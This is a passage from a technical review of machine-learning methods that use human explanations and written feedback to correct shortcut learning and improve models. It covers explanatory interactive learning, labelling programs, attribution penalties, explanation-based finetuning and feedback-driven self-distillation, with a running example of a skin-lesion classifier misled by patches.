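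Teso and Kersting tested the copies on pictures of clothing. Each picture had a grey square in one corner, like Ross and colleagues' digits, and the square's shade indicated the class in the training images but not in the test images. A small network trained without corrections scored 48.2%. Adding one copy of each training image, with a random shade in the square, raised this to 82.1%. Adding five copies raised it to 85.8%, about the same as the 85.3% from Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, but made the training set six times as large. A program supplied the corrections and made no mistakes.

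The same procedure would probably achieve less on the skin archive. In the clothing images, a random shade of grey is often close to another class's shade, so the copies include shirts with the shade that usually marks trousers, and these contradict the shortcut. Scrambling the patch in a photograph of a benign mole only adds another benign photograph without a patch to the 10,325 already in the archive. Only a malignant lesion with a patch would contradict the rule that a patch means benign, and correcting benign photographs never produces one. This may be one reason why painting over the patches only partly corrected Nauta and colleagues' network. Pasting patches into photographs of melanomas would address the problem directly.

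For the copies to work, the model must also be able to express the intended rule. Teso and Kersting used Ross and colleagues' tiny coloured images, in which two rules fit every label, and gave corrections in favour of one rule or the other. An ordinary SVM, which spreads its weight over many features, barely responded. A variant that favours using only a few features moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported.

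### When good explanations oversell a model

People who repeatedly correct a model also form an opinion of it. Teso and Kersting showed 17 undergraduates three learning sessions with identical images and predictions, so that only the explanations differed. After the session without explanations, 35% believed that the system had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels, and fell to 12% when they never did.

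That influence is useful only if the explanations the person sees are typical of the model. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) argues that they may not be. Active learning picks examples the model is uncertain about, so it tends to skip those where the model is confident and wrong. The person then sees a series of good answers with good reasons and concludes that the model works well everywhere. The paper calls this narrative bias. It can occur even when every explanation is faithful, because it comes from the choice of examples.

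In one example, 100 red points form 25 tight clusters, with 941 blue points scattered between them. A classifier trained on about ten points finds a few of the red clusters and confidently labels the others blue. Active learning then requests labels at the edges of the clusters already found. Even after 140 requests, it has not explored the other clusters.

*Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) instead lets the person choose the examples, guided by a summary of the whole model. The method trains a decision tree to imitate the classifier and presents the tree as a list of 5 to 30 rules. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicts death for patients aged 39 to 48 whose alkaline phosphate is above 73. A doctor can judge whether the rule is sensible and, if it is not, supply the record of a patient who contradicts it. In the skin archive, a summary that included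 "patch, therefore benign" would prompt the doctor to add a photograph of a melanoma beside a patch, which CAIPI's copies cannot provide. However, the summary would need "patch" as a named feature, and the experiments used tables of measurements, not photographs.

Popordanoska and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most members of a class and is usually right when it assigns that class. On the red and blue points, F1 averaged 70% with summaries and 52% to 55% with two kinds of active learning. Under active learning, the classifier's F1 was 30 to 34 points higher on the examples it selected than on the test set, which is the overselling they had predicted. With summaries, the examples made the classifier look worse than it was, because the simulated user was designed to supply examples the classifier had got wrong whenever there were any.

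The advantage in accuracy was much less clear on real data. Summaries gave the best or joint best F1 on 8 of 15 datasets, and on only 7 after the researchers flipped the labels of some clusters in each dataset to provoke confident mistakes.

A summary also hides some of the model's errors. Let ρ be the largest possible error between a model and its summary. Popordanoska and colleagues show that a person who corrects every mistake visible in the summary may still leave an error of up to 2ρ, with one ρ from the gap between the trained model and its summary and another from the gap between the ideal model and its own summary. Reading 20 rules also takes more effort than checking one photograph, so the researchers suggest showing summaries only occasionally during active learning. Their experiments used a simulated user instead of people. It normally picked the worst rule in the list about 90%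 of the time, and a less attentive version still did well on most of the data they tried.

The explanations a model gives can also mislead the person training it. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, point out that early in training the attributions can be arbitrarily bad and draw the person's attention to irrelevant parts of the example. They recommend hiding the explanations for the first few rounds.

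### Turning sentences into labelling rules

A correction in CAIPI produces copies of one example, whereas a written explanation can apply to thousands of examples if a program can interpret it. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced such a program, called BabbleLabble. In one of the paper's tasks, a classifier had to decide whether a sentence from a news article suggests that two named people are married. The annotator labels a sentence and explains the label, for instance by writing that the label is true because "her husband" appears within three words of the second name.

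A parser with about 200 hand-written templates translates the explanation into small labelling programs, each of which labels an example true or false, or abstains. Because sentences are ambiguous, the parser keeps every reading it finds. Thirty explanations for the marriage task produced 156 programs, and only 10% of them matched what the annotator meant.

Filters then remove most misreadings without further labels. A program has to give the correct answer for the sentence the annotator was explaining. If the annotator wrote that "his wife" comes right before a name, the parser might produce a program that treats "right" as a direction, but that program fails on the original sentence. The filters also discard programs that give the same answer for every sentence and programs that duplicate another. For the marriage task, 19 programs remained, and 84% of them were correct readings.

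The surviving programs label about 22,000 new sentences. The programs often disagree, so a statistical model estimates each program's accuracy from its pattern of agreement with the others and weights its votes accordingly. An ordinary classifier then trains on the resulting labels. The classifier can pick up patterns that no annotator mentioned. In a task about chemicals that cause diseases, for example, it gave a high weight to the words "could produce a". On average, the classifier's F1 score was 4.3 points higher than that of the weighted votes alone.

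Writing 30 explanations took about as long as giving 60 labels. The table compares the F1 scores of classifiers trained on explanations with those of classifiers trained on labels.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | 300 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriages in the news | 50.1% | 15.9% | 17.2% | 22.8% |
| Chemicals causing diseases | 42.3% | 32.6% | 37.5% | 41.9% |
| Kinases acting on proteins | 47.3% | 42.1% | 51.0% | 57.6% |

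For marriages, 3,000 labels gave only 41.8%, and it took 10,000 to do better than the explanations. The advantage is probably so large there because only 8% of the sentences are positive, so 60 labels include about five examples of a marriage. For proteins, 300 labels were enough to do better than the explanations. Ordinary labels always give better results once there are enough of them, because the programs make mistakes that people do not.

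Ten graduate students wrote the explanations about marriages and specialists wrote those about proteins, but the explanations about diseases were translated from program code that earlier researchers had written for the same task. Thirty rules that experts have already refined are likely to be more useful than thirty casual remarks.

Interpreting the explanations exactly as intended made little difference. When Hancock and colleagues replaced the parser's output with perfect translations made by hand, the average F1 rose only from 46.6% to 46.8%. Without the filters, it fell to 31.2%. They also searched for programs that differed from the annotator's meaning in a single detail, and 57% of the time they found one that was more accurate. For example, one annotator's rule that "husband" comes right before the first name was 13.6% accurate, while the same rule about the second name was 66.2%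 accurate. People seem to be better at pointing out relevant words than at stating the exact rule.

The templates cover words, their positions and word counts. They cannot express the doctor's sentence about the patches, because a labelling program needs a condition for answering "benign" or "malignant", and that sentence gives a reason to disregard a cue.

### Extra examples compared with attribution penalties

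These methods date from 2007 to 2020, and most of the experiments used models that are small by current standards. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested the idea on newer networks, compared it with attribution penalties, and checked whether the networks came to rely on different evidence.

They pasted pictures of ten kinds of clothing onto everyday photographs and trained networks to name the garment. Each dataset had one of three planted shortcuts: a coloured square in the top left corner, a background whose subject was paired with the garment, or a colour tint over the whole image. In training, the shortcut pointed to the correct garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the images. In the main test it was random, so it was correct 10% of the time. Instead of a human annotator, a program made the highlight by extracting the garment's outline from the original picture.

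The researchers used two architectures, a convolutional network (ResNet18) that they trained from scratch and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) that had already learned from a large image collection. They then added one of four terms to the usual loss, with a weight λ:

| Objective | Added term | What it asks of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | loss(output for the garment alone, label) | Name the garment when it appears on a plain background |
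| Uncertainty | KL(output with the garment covered, equal probabilities) | Favour no class when the garment is hidden |
| Invariance | sum of the attributions outside the outline | Have small input gradients outside the garment |
| Alignment | 1 − cosine similarity(attributions, outline) | Have input gradients that match the garment's outline |

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Sufficiency and Uncertainty create new images, while Invariance and Alignment constrain the attributions. With all four, the network still trains on the full images, unlike the SVM that Zaidan and colleagues trained only on highlighted phrases.

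Sufficiency raised average accuracy on the random-shortcut test by up to 4.8 percentage points, while Invariance and Alignment raised it by at most 1.6 points. However, Invariance and Alignment increased the share of the attribution inside the garment's outline by up to 14 points, much more than Sufficiency did. Evaluating the methods on plausibility alone would therefore have favored the ones that improved accuracy less.

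Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance on the shortcut by showing the networks the garment without the shortcut and the shortcut without the garment. With Sufficiency, the ResNet became better at naming garments shown alone, and the square or background alone less often produced the associated answer. Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less regular effects, probably because a cut-out garment removes the shortcut from the image, so the network has to get the answer from the garment. An attribution penalty leaves the shortcut in place and restricts only a local measure of its influence.

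Sufficiency worked best for squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the garment. It was weak and erratic for colour tints because the tint also covers the garment, so cutting out the background does not remove it. Rieger and colleagues had the same problem with their coloured digits. Invariance and Alignment came closer to Sufficiency on the tinted images, but their gains were still small and inconsistent.

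Uncertainty was the least reliable objective. It sometimes made the network less responsive to the shortcut alone, but often also made it worse at recognising the garment alone. Using all four objectives together helped with some of the squares, but often reduced accuracy considerably on images where the shortcut still held. The researchers had tuned each λ separately, so tuning them jointly might improve the combination. None of the objectives helped noticeably when there was no shortcut to unlearn. The transformer showed the same overall pattern, but had less room for improvement because it did better to begin with.

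Better behaviour did not make the attributions more faithful either. Dembinsky and colleagues altered each image's pixels in order from highest attribution to lowest, and then in reverse. If an attribution is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first run and late in the second. For the ResNet with strongly predictive backgrounds, Sufficiency increased accuracy and reliance on the garment, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods they tried.

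When the squares were strongly predictive, the combined objective improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the attributions towards the garment more than it had shifted the network's behaviour. A high faithfulness score does not guarantee good behaviour, since an attribution that points to the square is perfectly faithful when the network relies on it.

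The planted shortcuts make these measurements possible, but they are easier to handle than many real ones. The researchers knew what the shortcut was and had an exact outline of the garment, whereas a doctor's outline of a lesion is imprecise and may leave out a second shortcut that nobody has noticed. They also chose each λ by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts, which makes the gains look larger. A developer who has not identified the shortcut cannot build such a test.

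Even the strongest shortcut was wrong in 5% of the training images, or about 1,000 of 20,000, so training on the labels alone partly discouraged the network from using it. Training on the skin archive's labels provides no such discouragement, and we cannot tell from the benchmark whether cut-out lesions would be enough there. The benchmark also lacks the control with random highlights that undermined the earlier results on visual question answering. Dembinsky and colleagues propose training towards deliberately uninformative highlights as future work, along with tests on natural shortcuts in medical images.

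## Training a model to write the explanation with the answer

The labelling programs in the previous section could use a sentence only if a parser could turn it into a rule. A language model has no such limit, because developers can make the sentence part of the text that the model learns to write. The training target is then the label together with a free-text explanation, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to both:

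loss = −log p(label, explanation | input)

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, so the loss is a sum with a term for each one. A word in the human explanation adds more to the loss if the model gave it a low probability.

### The order of explanation and answer

The explanation can come before the answer or after it, and the loss splits accordingly:

explanation first: −log p(explanation | input) − log p(label | input, explanation)

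answer first: −log p(label | input) − log p(explanation | input, label)

Suppose a model trained on doctors' reports is given a photograph of a mole. If it writes "the border is irregular and the colour uneven" before "malignant", its answer can depend on that description. If it writes "malignant" first, the explanation cannot affect the answer. Training on explanations may still improve a model that answers first, but only through shared weights, because learning to describe borders may also improve the features it uses to predict the label.

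*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) compared the two orders. Its dataset adds crowd workers' explanations to about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. One pair is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." Its label is "contradiction", and its explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

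The experiments used recurrent networks, an older and much smaller kind of language model than today's. With labels alone, the network classified 84.0% of the test pairs correctly. An answer-first network, which also learned to write an explanation after its label, scored the same. An explanation contains many words and a label only one, so the explanation loss is much the larger of the two, and the researchers used a weighted sum:

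loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

They set α to 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on validation data. They graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand. Of the explanations that came with a correct label, only 35% were correct.

In the explanation-first version, one network wrote an explanation and another predicted the label from that explanation alone, without seeing the two sentences. The share of correct explanations rose to 50%, and to 64% with an attention mechanism that let the writing network look back at individual words. Label accuracy fell to about 82%. The second network was right 97% of the time when it read human explanations, so most of its errors came from the explanations the first network wrote. Putting the explanation first has this drawback because the model learns to answer from human explanations in training but has only its own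 in use.

### When an explanation adds information

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, place this method in a framework that also covers the penalties and extra examples of the previous two sections. They describe training as a search for the most probable weights θ, given the inputs X and the labels Y:

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) × p(θ)

The term p(Y | X, θ) measures how well the weights predict the labels, and the prior p(θ) favours some weights over others independently of the labels. An explanation can be added to Y as a target that the model learns to produce, or to X as an input that the model reads before answering. It can also shape the prior. For example, an attribution penalty makes weights that rely on the patch less probable. Training a model to write the explanation first combines the first two roles, because the explanation is a target while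 the model writes it and an input when the model writes the answer.

In the studies up to 2021 that Hase and Bansal reviewed, using free-text explanations as training targets never improved task accuracy. They called it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on its answers. They thought explanations would be more promising as inputs. But a new example doesn't come with an explanation, and one written by a human would often give away the label. Their model therefore searches the training data for explanations of similar examples and uses those as input.

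To find out when this helps, they built an artificial task. Each example is a sequence of 20 integers, and the label indicates whether one number occurs more often than another. The first integer, the index, determines two candidate pairs of numbers, and the second determines which pair to count. An explanation gives the index and both pairs. For example, the explanation for index 962 gives the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27). If the second integer is 1, the label is 1 when the sequence has more 80s than 40s. The training set had 5,000 sequences and 500 different indexes.

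Accuracy was about 62% without explanations (guessing gives 50%) and above 98% with retrieved explanations. Training without explanations on ten times as many sequences raised accuracy to only 87%. But when there were only a few indexes, the model learned what to count from the labels and was as accurate as if it had been given the explanations. Removing the index from the sequences kept the model from finding the matching explanation and lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%.

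In one variation, which resembles the skin archive, Hase and Bansal made the two pairs agree in every training sequence, so that counting either pair gave the right label, and made them independent in the test. Even explanations that named only the correct pair did not lead the model to count it. Accuracy stayed at about 75%, which a model can reach by answering 1 whenever either pair points to 1. A person would read the two named numbers as an instruction to count them, but this model processed them as two more integers at the end of a sequence, and training gave it no reason to do otherwise as long as both rules fitted the labels. The doctor's sentence about the patches would fail in the same way with a model that had not already learned what such sentences mean.

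Retrieved explanations gave no statistically significant gain on real data. With all of e-SNLI, accuracy was 91.1% without them and 91.4% with them. On a dataset about relations between people and organisations, doubling the labelled examples from 5,000 to 10,000 gave a significant gain of 1.3 points. Hase and Bansal list several conditions that may not have been met on the real data, including that the explanations contain information the model could not infer by itself, are relevant to other examples, and can be interpreted by the model. They expected larger language models to understand explanations better but need them less, because the models store more knowledge.

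### Explanations against planted shortcuts

Two years later, larger models did benefit. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, on four datasets with human explanations, training it to write the explanation before the answer. For each run, they selected 1,000 training examples in which a cue, such as the length of the text or the tense of its first verb, agreed perfectly with the label. In the test set, the cue had only its natural relation to the label. The table gives test accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model, and the last two columns are averages over the cues.

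| Task | No planted cue: labels only | No planted cue: with explanations | Planted cue: labels only | Planted cue: with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two sentences makes sense | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Whether a factual claim is true | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Whether one sentence entails another (e-SNLI) | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Whether a post is offensive | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |

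Explanations led to large gains on the two tasks where the cues had done the most harm, and little or no gain on the others. They reduced the average correlation between the model's answers and the cue from 0.38 to 0.17. Without a planted cue, explanations usually reduced accuracy somewhat.

People did not have to know the cue for explanations to help. In one condition, a program sorted the texts into two clusters by their numerical representations, and cluster membership served as the shortcut. A reader would hardly notice this cue, let alone highlight it or write a sentence against it. On e-SNLI, the cue lowered accuracy to 70.6% when the model was trained on labels alone. With explanations, accuracy was 89.2%, the same as without any cue.

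An earlier experiment by Camburu and colleagues suggests how this could work. Crowd workers had written the second sentence of each pair, and their habits helped give away the label. "Nobody", for instance, occurs mostly in contradictions. A network that saw only the second sentence used these habits to get 66 of the first 100 test labels right, but it wrote correct explanations for only about 7. A cue that predicts the label is usually little help in predicting what a person would write, so a model has to process the rest of the input to lower the explanation loss. If it then bases its answer on the explanation, the cue has less influence. But the model can still use the cue to choose its answer and write an explanation to match, and this may have happened in some cases. When the length of a post gave away whether it was offensive, accuracy was 50.4% with labels alone and 53.4% with explanations,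 both close to guessing.

The benefit depended on model size. Explanations added an average of 6.9 points for the largest GPT-3 model and 1.8 for the smallest across all tasks and cues. Without a planted cue, they lowered the smallest model's score by 13.2 points, probably because it wrote poor explanations and then relied on them.

The benefit of explanations also depended on the strength of the cue. Ludan and colleagues varied this strength for the cluster cue on e-SNLI and found that explanations helped only when the correlation between cue and label exceeded 0.8. In the skin archive, the correlation between patches and benign labels is only about 0.3, because more than half of the benign photographs have no patch, yet the patches misled the networks badly. A threshold from one text dataset may not apply to images, but these results don't show that written explanations would have solved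 the problem in the skin archive.

Explanations written by the model produced most of the gain that human explanations did. The researchers gave GPT-3 ten examples with human explanations, then had it explain the remaining training examples given the correct labels. Training on its explanations added 8.3 points on factual claims and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human ones. Most of the gain therefore required no knowledge that the model lacked. Training on explanations seems to have changed which abilities the model used for the task.

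### Scrambled and meaningless explanations

Random highlights worked as well as human ones in the visual question answering experiments, so any gain from explanations needs a control. Ludan and colleagues gave each training example the explanation of another example with the same label. These swapped explanations still raised accuracy by 2.85 points on average, more than a quarter of the 10.25-point gain from the correct ones.

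A swapped explanation still carries information about the label, though. In e-SNLI, the wording of the explanation alone is enough to predict the label with 97% accuracy, so an explanation taken from another contradiction still gives the model information about what contradictions have in common.

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) went further in *Regularization Through Reasoning* and used random words. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open language model, to score how natural, comprehensive and relevant the replies in a conversation were. Language models supplied all the explanations and most of the scores, and human experts scored only one set of 500 conversations. Three models rated each conversation under four prompts. The researchers averaged the twelve scores, and one of the models merged the twelve explanations into one. Training with explanations gave a lower loss on the test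 scores in all 18 combinations of six conversation collections and three qualities.

For the control, the researchers mixed the six collections and replaced each explanation with random words of various kinds. The table gives the squared error of the naturalness scores after one pass through the data, averaged here over the seven test sets.

| Text added to the score in training | Average squared error | Share of the full gain |
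|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 | 0% |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 21% |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 | 45% |
| Random words from explanations with the same score | 0.0150 | 53% |
| Original explanations | 0.0124 | 100% |

Words drawn from all the explanations produced almost half of the gain, even though they contain no reason for any particular score and no hint of what the score is. In two further versions, which drew common words more often, the share was only 35% to 37%. Choosing words by score added little. The rest of the gain required real explanations, with their sentences intact and attached to the right conversation. These shares are rough because Shah and colleagues do not report how much the errors vary between training runs.

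Some explanations justified the score, for instance by pointing to repetitive phrasing, and others gave the rating model's confidence and the reasons for it. Training on either type, or on both, gave similar results. Explanations cut to their first 25 to 50 words worked about as well as complete ones, perhaps because the complete ones tended to open with an overall verdict.

Shah and colleagues suggest that random words act as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Models trained on scores alone often got worse on test data after the first pass, while those trained with explanations remained stable. But the comparison with random words uses results from the end of the first pass, usually before that decline began, so regularisation doesn't fully explain them.

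They also measured the models' next-word probabilities after each of the 32 layers. In models trained with explanations, these probabilities were spread over more words in the later layers and usually a little more concentrated at the end, which the researchers interpret as more thorough deliberation. A simpler possibility is that a model that has learned to write varied sentences may spread probability over more words than one that has learned to write only a score. Taking the same measurements on the models trained on random words would help decide between these interpretations, but the paper reports them only for models trained with real explanations or none.

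Training a model to write extra text does not always help. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to reproduce its two input sentences instead of writing an explanation, and tested how useful its internal representations were for ten other tasks. This network did significantly worse than the network trained on labels alone in six comparisons and better in two. The network trained on explanations did better in four and worse in one. The content of the text mattered in all three studies, but comparing training with and without explanations overstates how much. In the two newer studies, about a fifth to a half of the gain remained when the text no longer explained the example.

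### What people leave out of their explanations

In e-SNLI, annotators were shown each pair of sentences with its label and asked to explain the label. Their explanations justify a known answer and may not describe how they would have found it. The procedure also does little to guard against wrong labels, since an annotator who sees a contradiction labeled "neutral" has to write a reason for "neutral". The explanations that GPT-3 wrote for Ludan and colleagues have the same limitation, because GPT-3 was also given the label.

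Many of the explanations are also incomplete, partly by design. For contradictions and neutral pairs, Camburu and colleagues accepted one reason even if there were several. For entailment, they asked annotators to justify every part of the second sentence that was missing from the first, but annotators had an incentive to be brief and often justified only one part. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, scored with partial credit, the error rate was about 10% overall and almost 20% for entailment. A model trained on incomplete explanations learns to omit reasons too, and the loss penalizes it for adding a valid reason that the annotator left out.

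Other explanations followed the formula "just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", which restates the label without giving a reason. The researchers searched for such templates and had 11% of the explanations rewritten. In one case, the trained network still used the formula. It was given a sentence about three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street facing the camera, and a second sentence saying that three people in hoods posed for a picture. The correct label is entailment, but the network predicted "neutral" and generated the explanation that just because the men were in the middle of a street did not mean they were posing. An annotator might have written this for a neutral pair, but here it leaves out the camera, the one detail that mattered.

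### Learning the form of an explanation

The same answer-first network could give correct answers with wrong explanations. Camburu and colleagues tested it, without further training, on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied kinds of text. It labelled 57% of the pairs correctly, well above the roughly one third expected from guessing. Among the first 100 pairs, only 2% of the explanations that accompanied a correct label were correct, and most were nonsense or off-topic, so the explanations did not show how the network had found those labels.

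On familiar data, the explanations would have looked much better without necessarily being more faithful. Today's models write fluently about almost anything, so readers can no longer spot an unfaithful explanation by looking for nonsense. Ludan and colleagues say explicitly that they use explanations as a training signal and do not claim that the explanations describe the model faithfully. Writing the explanation first lets the answer depend on the text, but it doesn't ensure that the text mentions everything the answer depends on.

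The explanation loss measures only how closely the model's words match a person's explanation of the example. A skin classifier that follows the patch rule can therefore have the same explanation loss as one that judges the lesion.

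## Learning from written feedback on a model's own answers

In the earlier example of written feedback, a doctor pointed out that a model's report had wrongly described a lesion's border as regular. Suppose this mistake is in the third sentence of a 500-word report that concludes "benign". Reinforcement learning usually gives such a report a single number, perhaps 0 for a wrong conclusion. The doctor's comment also shows where the mistake is and how to correct it.

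### What a single score hides

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning for language models, has the model answer the same question several times. It compares the reward for each answer with the average for the group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If only one report in a group of four reaches the right conclusion, its advantage is 0.75, and the other three get −0.25 each. In a wrong report, that −0.25 applies equally to the false sentence about the border and a correct description of the colour. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output caused its result.

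If all four reports are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out that this happens on exactly the problems where extra supervision would be most useful. Comments can also help train a better reward model, but the methods below use them to change the model that wrote the answer.

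### Training on revised answers

The most direct way to use a comment is to have a model revise its answer and then train on the revision. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) called this Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) and tested it on summaries of Reddit posts.

First, a model summarises a post. A person reads both and comments on the summary's most important shortcoming, for instance that it omits the question the writer was asking. The model then receives the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five revisions. The researchers ask a model whether each revision incorporates the comment, and keep the one for which it gives "Yes" the highest probability. Finally, they fine-tune a model to write that revision when given only the post, so that it learns to write the better summary at the first attempt.

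ILF can be read as Bayesian inference, in which evidence turns a prior distribution into a posterior. The prior is the model's own distribution over summaries x of a post c, and the evidence is that the summary is good:

p(x | c, good) ∝ π(x | c) × p(good | c, x)

Here π(x | c) is the probability that the model writes x. In principle, a developer could sample from the posterior by generating many summaries and keeping the good ones, but those may be rare. Commenting and revising gives a second distribution, q, in which good summaries should be more common. ILF then tries to raise a lower bound on the probability that the model writes a good summary:

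log p(good | c) ≥ Σₓ q(x | c) × log [π(x | c) × p(good | c, x) / q(x | c)]

Writing, commenting, revising and selecting improve q while the model stays fixed. Fine-tuning then improves the model while q stays fixed, by minimising −log π(x | c) on the selected revisions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can be interpreted in a similar Bayesian way when it includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The argument for ILF assumes that the comments are informative and that following them improves the summary. If a comment is wrong, q shifts towards worse summaries, and the derivation does not correct for this.

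In Scheurer and colleagues' experiment, 31 annotators from a data-labelling company provided the feedback, and 77% of the comments concerned missing content. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 5,000 posts. Human evaluators then ranked summaries of 698 other posts against human-written ones.

| Model | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
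| Fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| The model that wrote the unrevised summaries | 22.5% |

ILF's lead over training on human summaries is small, given that each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. ILF also didn't save much work. Annotators took 183 seconds on average to write a comment, compared with 196 seconds to write an ideal summary and 62 to choose between two summaries. Using a reward model trained on those choices to pick the best of 64 summaries outperformed all the fine-tuned models. The two kinds of feedback complemented each other. When the reward model picked from 64 summaries generated by the ILF model, evaluators preferred the result to the human summary 50.8% of the time.

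The comments also accounted for only part of the improvement in the revisions. When Scheurer and colleagues just told the model to improve its summary, evaluators preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time. This rose to 63.9% when the model was given a comment, and to 69.1% when it also selected the best of five revisions. The selected revisions addressed the comment's main point 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions written without the comment. The comments therefore helped, but the model achieved about half of the final improvement over an even 50% without them. The selection step was also fairly crude, because picking the longest revision worked better than asking the model which one followed the comment.

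The models of the time had trouble using comments at all. In a simpler test, models had to delete up to three named offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded in 38.5% of cases, and a version with 6.7 billion succeeded in 8.2%. Today's small models are much better at this, and the 2026 experiments below mostly train models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

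### Using the same model as teacher and student

A revision may change sentences that were already fine, and fine-tuning on it gives every token equal weight. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require revisions, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities. Here the student and the teacher are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains the feedback.

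The student answers question x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and then receives feedback f. The teacher does not write a new answer. It processes the student's answer and, at each position t, computes its own probabilities for the next token. The loss adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

loss = Σₜ KL( p(next token | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(next token | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise the loss could also fall if the teacher moved towards the student and ignored the feedback. The effect on a token that the student wrote depends on the logarithm of a ratio:

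advantageₜ = log [ p(yₜ | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

SDPO computes an advantage for each token. It is negative if the feedback makes the token less likely, and close to zero if the feedback makes no difference. GRPO computes one advantage for the whole answer.

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model, Qwen3-8B, answered with `list(range(1, n + 1))`. Python's `range` stops before its second number, so this list ends with n. The feedback was "Don't include n." The correct code is now `range(1, n)`, which differs from the model's answer only after the `n`. The table uses invented probabilities to show the calculation.

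| Token in the answer | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0 |
| `n` | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| `+` | 0.92 | 0.10 | −2.2 |
| `1` (after the plus sign) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.0 |

Training makes the plus sign much less likely and barely changes the probabilities of the other tokens in the answer. The loss compares all the likely next tokens, so training also raises the probability of the closing bracket that should have followed the n. In the real example, the advantages were also close to zero for most of the answer and negative around the mistake.

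But the original answer was correct under the usual reading of "from 1 to n". Training would still change it, because the loss has no term for whether the feedback is right.

### What program errors can teach

In the main SDPO experiment, the model wrote code for 131 programming-contest problems, and a program generated feedback containing error messages and failed tests. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the teacher's prompt included that solution instead of the errors. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

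Only part of this gain came from written feedback. Hübotter and colleagues varied the contents of the teacher's prompt and compared the results after up to 60 training steps.

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| The model's own correct solutions | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the student's original attempt | 44.5% |

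The correct solutions helped slightly more than the error messages, and using both worked much better than using either alone. On science questions and tool use, where the teacher received no written feedback and only the model's successful attempts, SDPO still averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

When the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token received the same one, accuracy fell but remained above GRPO's. The feedback was therefore useful even when training didn't assign credit to particular tokens. Fine-tuning on correct answers written by the teacher, which is close to ILF, reached 42.7% and damaged the model's other abilities more than SDPO did.

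### Turning second attempts into first attempts

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, return to writing second attempts, but use a reward to decide how much to learn from each. The model makes a first attempt y₀ at a question x₀, receives a critique, and makes a second attempt y₁. Training then changes the probability of writing y₁ in response to the question alone:

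update ∝ [reward(y₁) − average reward of the first attempts] × gradient of log π(y₁ | x₀)

Comparing second attempts with first attempts lets the model learn from the second attempts even when all of them are right. Suppose a quarter of the first attempts are right and the critiques are so helpful that every second attempt is right. Each second attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 over the first attempts. If the second attempts were compared only with each other, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from its best answers.

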